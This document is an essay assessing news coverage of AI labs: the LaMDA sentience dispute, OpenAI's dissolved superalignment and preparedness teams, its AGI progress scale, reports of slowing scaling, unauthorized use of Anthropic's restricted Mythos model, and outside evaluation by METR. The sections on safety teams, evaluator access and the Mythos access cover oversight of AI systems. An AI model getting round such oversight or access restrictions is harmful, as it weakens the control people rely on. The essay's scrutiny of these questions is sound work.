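Kahn found that AI researchers, who often disagree, almost all thought Lemoine was wrong. Their agreement deserves some weight because they knew how easily such programs produce convincing text, but it does not settle the question. People who build or criticise language models are not necessarily experts on consciousness, for which there is no accepted test. Many of the reactions were also tweets from a single weekend by people who could read each other's posts, so they were hardly independent.

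Lemoine was unavailable while Metz was reporting the story. Metz interviewed Marcus and Gebru, both already critics of the technology, but no expert who took the possibility of sentience seriously. Sutskever and Agüera y Arcas appear only as Gebru's examples of hype. Such limited sourcing is understandable in a quick news article, but Metz's reporting supports the claim that Lemoine had no good evidence, which is narrower than the headline.

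AI companies now publicly disagree about the question. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Business Standard reported both positions in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), after Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. Anthropic's uncertainty doesn't vindicate Lemoine, since it concerns far more capable models than LaMDA. But a reporter who wrote the same flat headline about a current model would have to explain why a leading developer is less sure.

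### What readers can check

Because Metz named her sources, readers can compare their accounts with what they said elsewhere. Gebru told both Bloomberg and WIRED that she had offered to leave after a transition period, and Dean's email also mentions "an end date". Since Gebru and Dean were on opposite sides of the dispute, the detail they agree on is probably right.

Dean told staff that Gebru had urged them to stop work on diversity programs, but he left out the second half of her advice. In the email that Platformer published, she told colleagues to stop writing documents, because nothing came of them, and to seek accountability from leaders and pressure from outside.

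His criticism of the paper is harder to check. Anyone can read the published version, which lists no Google affiliations and credits "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", evidently Mitchell. But it cites web pages accessed in January 2021, so it is not quite the draft that Google rejected, and readers cannot tell from its references what the draft left out.

Neither CNN nor Simonite reproduced the document that Bengio read aloud, so readers have only Gebru's account of Google's original objections. The LaMDA article has a similar gap because Google gave only the conclusion of its review, although readers can test Marcus's argument for themselves.

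## Unnamed insiders and company statements: safety, progress and security at the AI labs

Gebru and Dean argued under their own names, but many people with inside knowledge of AI companies would risk their jobs by doing so. Four Bloomberg articles from 2024 to 2026 combine what such people told reporters with what the companies were willing to confirm, in proportions that vary widely.

### The end of OpenAI's superalignment team

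In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. On May 17, 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* reported that the team no longer existed as a separate group. Both leaders had announced their resignations that week.

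That copy doesn't name a reporter. The fuller copy of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick doesn't either, so it is not certain that Metz wrote the article.

The main facts came from named sources. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (computing power). Anonymous sources supplied only details, such as that Sutskever had stopped working from the San Francisco office and that his exit finally prompted Leike to leave.

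Before the resignations, in November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, had fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and Altman was back within days.

Leike ran the team, so he was well placed to know whether it was short of computing power, but he did not say how much it had received. OpenAI did not address the point in its reply. The promise was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, which would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips.

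OpenAI told Axios that the integration had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). If so, it started before either leader's public announcement and may have been one reason they left rather than a response to their leaving.

OpenAI chose John Schulman, one of its founders, to take over its alignment work. He had left by August, as had at least seven other safety researchers whom Fortune (2024) named. These departures make OpenAI's reassurance look weak, though they don't prove the work stopped.

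The Bloomberg article also mentioned a preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, among the remaining safety groups. The same argument arose over that team in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. A spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

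According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The former head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, has moved to work on self-improving AI. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, as Bloomberg had done in 2024.

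Spreading safety staff around a company can help because they sit next to the engineers who build the models, but it also makes it harder to say who is responsible for stopping a dangerous release. In early August 2026, after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Someone there could evidently still slow development, though OpenAI hasn't said who. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also disbanded a third group, a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

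### Five levels of progress

On July 11, 2024, Metz and Shirin Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had drawn up a scale for its progress towards AGI, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). It has five levels:

1. AI that can hold a conversation in ordinary language.
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
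3. "Agents", which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. AI that can come up with new innovations.
5. "Organisations", or AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives had presented the scale at a staff meeting two days earlier and said OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. A company spokesperson provided all of this information, and OpenAI already planned to show the levels to investors and other outsiders, so it was not a leak. The article is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted people to think about its progress, but much weaker evidence of the progress itself, since a company that needs investors benefits from saying it is close to the next level.

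A person who had no permission to talk to the press said that leaders had also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4, which OpenAI thought showed some human-like reasoning. TechCentral, a South African site that republished the article, included an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company is always testing new capabilities internally. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the demonstration. By November OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, and the project demonstrated may well have been an early version of it.

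The top of the scale doesn't fit the phrase "human-level" well. Level 5 describes a system that can do the work of a whole organization, which no single person can do. Level 2 arguably goes beyond any individual too, because a program that solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate would do so far faster. But organizations consist of people with ordinary abilities, so many copies of a human-level system might reach level 5 if they could coordinate, without any one copy being smarter than a person.

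The order of the levels is also doubtful. Plenty of people without doctorates work unsupervised for days, and some run grocery stores or taxi companies. An AI system could therefore reach level 3, or even level 5 for a simple business, before level 2. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress, and as Metz and Ghaffary reported it, the scale included no test for when a model had reached a level.

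### Scaling laws

The article that relied most on insiders was "OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI", published in November 2024. It was about whether the industry's main method for improving AI was reaching its limits. Metz is the first of its four authors, followed by Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love, according to the blog of Willison, an independent AI researcher they interviewed for the article.

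That method is based on scaling laws. Researchers found that a language model's errors fell along a predictable curve as they increased its size, data and computing power. They measure those errors by the model's loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model receives the first three words, it assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 0.11 if it is 90%. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

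In the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, led by the physicist Jared Kaplan, the loss L depended on computing power C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cut it by about 21%. The returns diminish because each further cut of 11% requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. The law concerns the prediction of text, and does not specify how much better a model with a lower loss will be at programming.

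The Bloomberg reporters described a cruder belief than the scaling law, that more of everything "will inevitably pave the way for greater leaps forward". They were probably right that many investors believed this, but a disappointing model could refute that belief without refuting the scaling law.

### What insiders said about three models

The reporters stated how many people stood behind most of their claims about unreleased models. The full text that NDTV republished has these:

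| Model | What unnamed people told Bloomberg | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | It missed the company's performance target, struggled in late summer with coding questions outside its training, and was so far a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5 | Two |
| OpenAI's Orion | A shortage of coding data was partly to blame for the weak coding | Two |
| OpenAI's Orion | OpenAI was unlikely to release it before early 2025 | One |
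| Google's next Gemini | It was falling short of internal expectations | Three |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic was having trouble developing it | Two |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | It beat the older Opus in tests, but by less than its size and cost should have delivered | One |

Some evidence about 3.5 Opus was also public. Willison and others had noticed that Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available models.

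OpenAI declined to comment, and Google DeepMind said it was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini". Anthropic pointed the reporters to a five-hour podcast in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the term "scaling laws" a misnomer: "They're not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities." He said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain, and that a shortage of data was one thing that could derail progress. He also said Anthropic still planned to release 3.5 Opus, but would not say when.

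That same week, Altman responded to the talk of a slowdown by writing on X, "There is no wall." He was disputing the idea that progress was ending, and someone could agree with him and still think Orion was a disappointment.

Later events mostly support the insiders. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which fits the timing one source had given. Evidence about its quality came much later, when Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, against 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. On a scale that combines many tests of ability, GPT-4.5 scored 137, while GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. So the big new model was better than GPT-4o, but o1 had already scored higher without any real improvement in loss. The scores come from a competitor's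 own version of the scale, although OpenAI itself published the loss figures.

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. One would expect this if the model was too expensive for what it could do, but a company can drop a product for other reasons, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the insiders' account. The claim about Gemini has the most sources but is the hardest to assess, because nobody outside Google knows what the company expected internally. Even a very good model could have fallen short of those expectations.

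### Whether progress was slowing

The reporters wrote more generally that the companies were "seeing diminishing returns" and that the setbacks raised doubts about heavy investment in AI and about whether AGI was feasible. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in its dispute over AI ethics, told them that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expected models to keep improving but thought the earlier pace had not been sustainable.

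That inference turned out to be wrong. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024, seven months before the article, so progress was probably speeding up while the insiders were describing their disappointment. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, scores continued to rise, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

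Orion's problems concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the improvement came from the next stage, where companies increasingly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. This is how o3 could score 22 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. In hindsight, o1 deserved a much more prominent place in the Bloomberg article, where the team mentioned it late, as one of several newer directions.

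Pretraining was also still improving models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code they had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The slow early period helps explain why people working on pretraining in 2024 were discouraged.

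These figures still don't test the scaling law directly, because they show loss against date and the law relates loss to computing power. Raschka, who reads them as proof that pretraining has not hit a plateau, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

Kaplan (2026) gives the best explanation of what changed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, and Faisal notes that outsiders had assumed far more. Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better methods.

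His account partly vindicates the insiders, because making models bigger was not enough. Mitchell was right that companies would need "different training approaches", but they found some, so the trouble with three models in 2024 was a poor guide to the next two years.

### Unauthorized users of Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that a small group had been using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had offered only to selected organizations. The article relied on one person, who feared reprisal, and on documentation the reporters had viewed. The group met in a private online forum and gained access, which involved a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

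One anonymous source's word alone would be weak support for such a serious claim. The documentation makes the claim considerably stronger, although readers cannot tell what the documentation contained or how much of the story it covered.

The person also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the users had not attempted cyberattacks and had done harmless tasks such as building simple websites. This is plausible, but someone close enough to the group to know its habits might also want to protect it. Records of the users' prompts would show whether the account is true, and Anthropic is most likely to have them.

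Anthropic told Bloomberg it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside supplier's systems. That wording does not confirm the access, but Anthropic did not deny it either. It said it had found no sign so far that the access reached beyond the supplier's environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. It does not appear to have published a final result.

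David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a breach "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, and he thought that thousands of their employees could probably use it. That is a sensible concern about restricted releases, and it applies equally to the "certain trusted partners" for whom the government later cleared Mythos 5. He also said that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was how easy this breach had been. The word "leaked" in the headline also goes too far, because Bloomberg's source described people using the model, and nothing in the reports suggests that they took a copy of it.

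### What insiders add and who can check it

The companies probably wouldn't have disclosed most of this themselves. OpenAI was asking investors for money and had no reason to announce that its next big model had missed its target. Without the reporting, the public would have heard only that Google was "pleased with the progress" on Gemini. Anthropic's statement about Mythos was a response to the report, so the public might otherwise have learned of the access much later or never.

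Readers cannot question the unnamed sources, learn their motives or check whether two of them were repeating the same secondhand account. The reporters can ask about all this before they publish, but readers have to trust that they did. Specific claims help because readers can check them later. They could tell within months whether "early next year" was right, but they may never be able to test a claim about "internal expectations".

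Letting outsiders examine a company solves only part of the problem. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Unlike an anonymous source, the assessors put their names to their conclusions and explained what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

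Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. It plans to give evaluators from several organizations continuing access to its systems and data. These evaluators could check some of the claims that now reach the public only through insiders, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.
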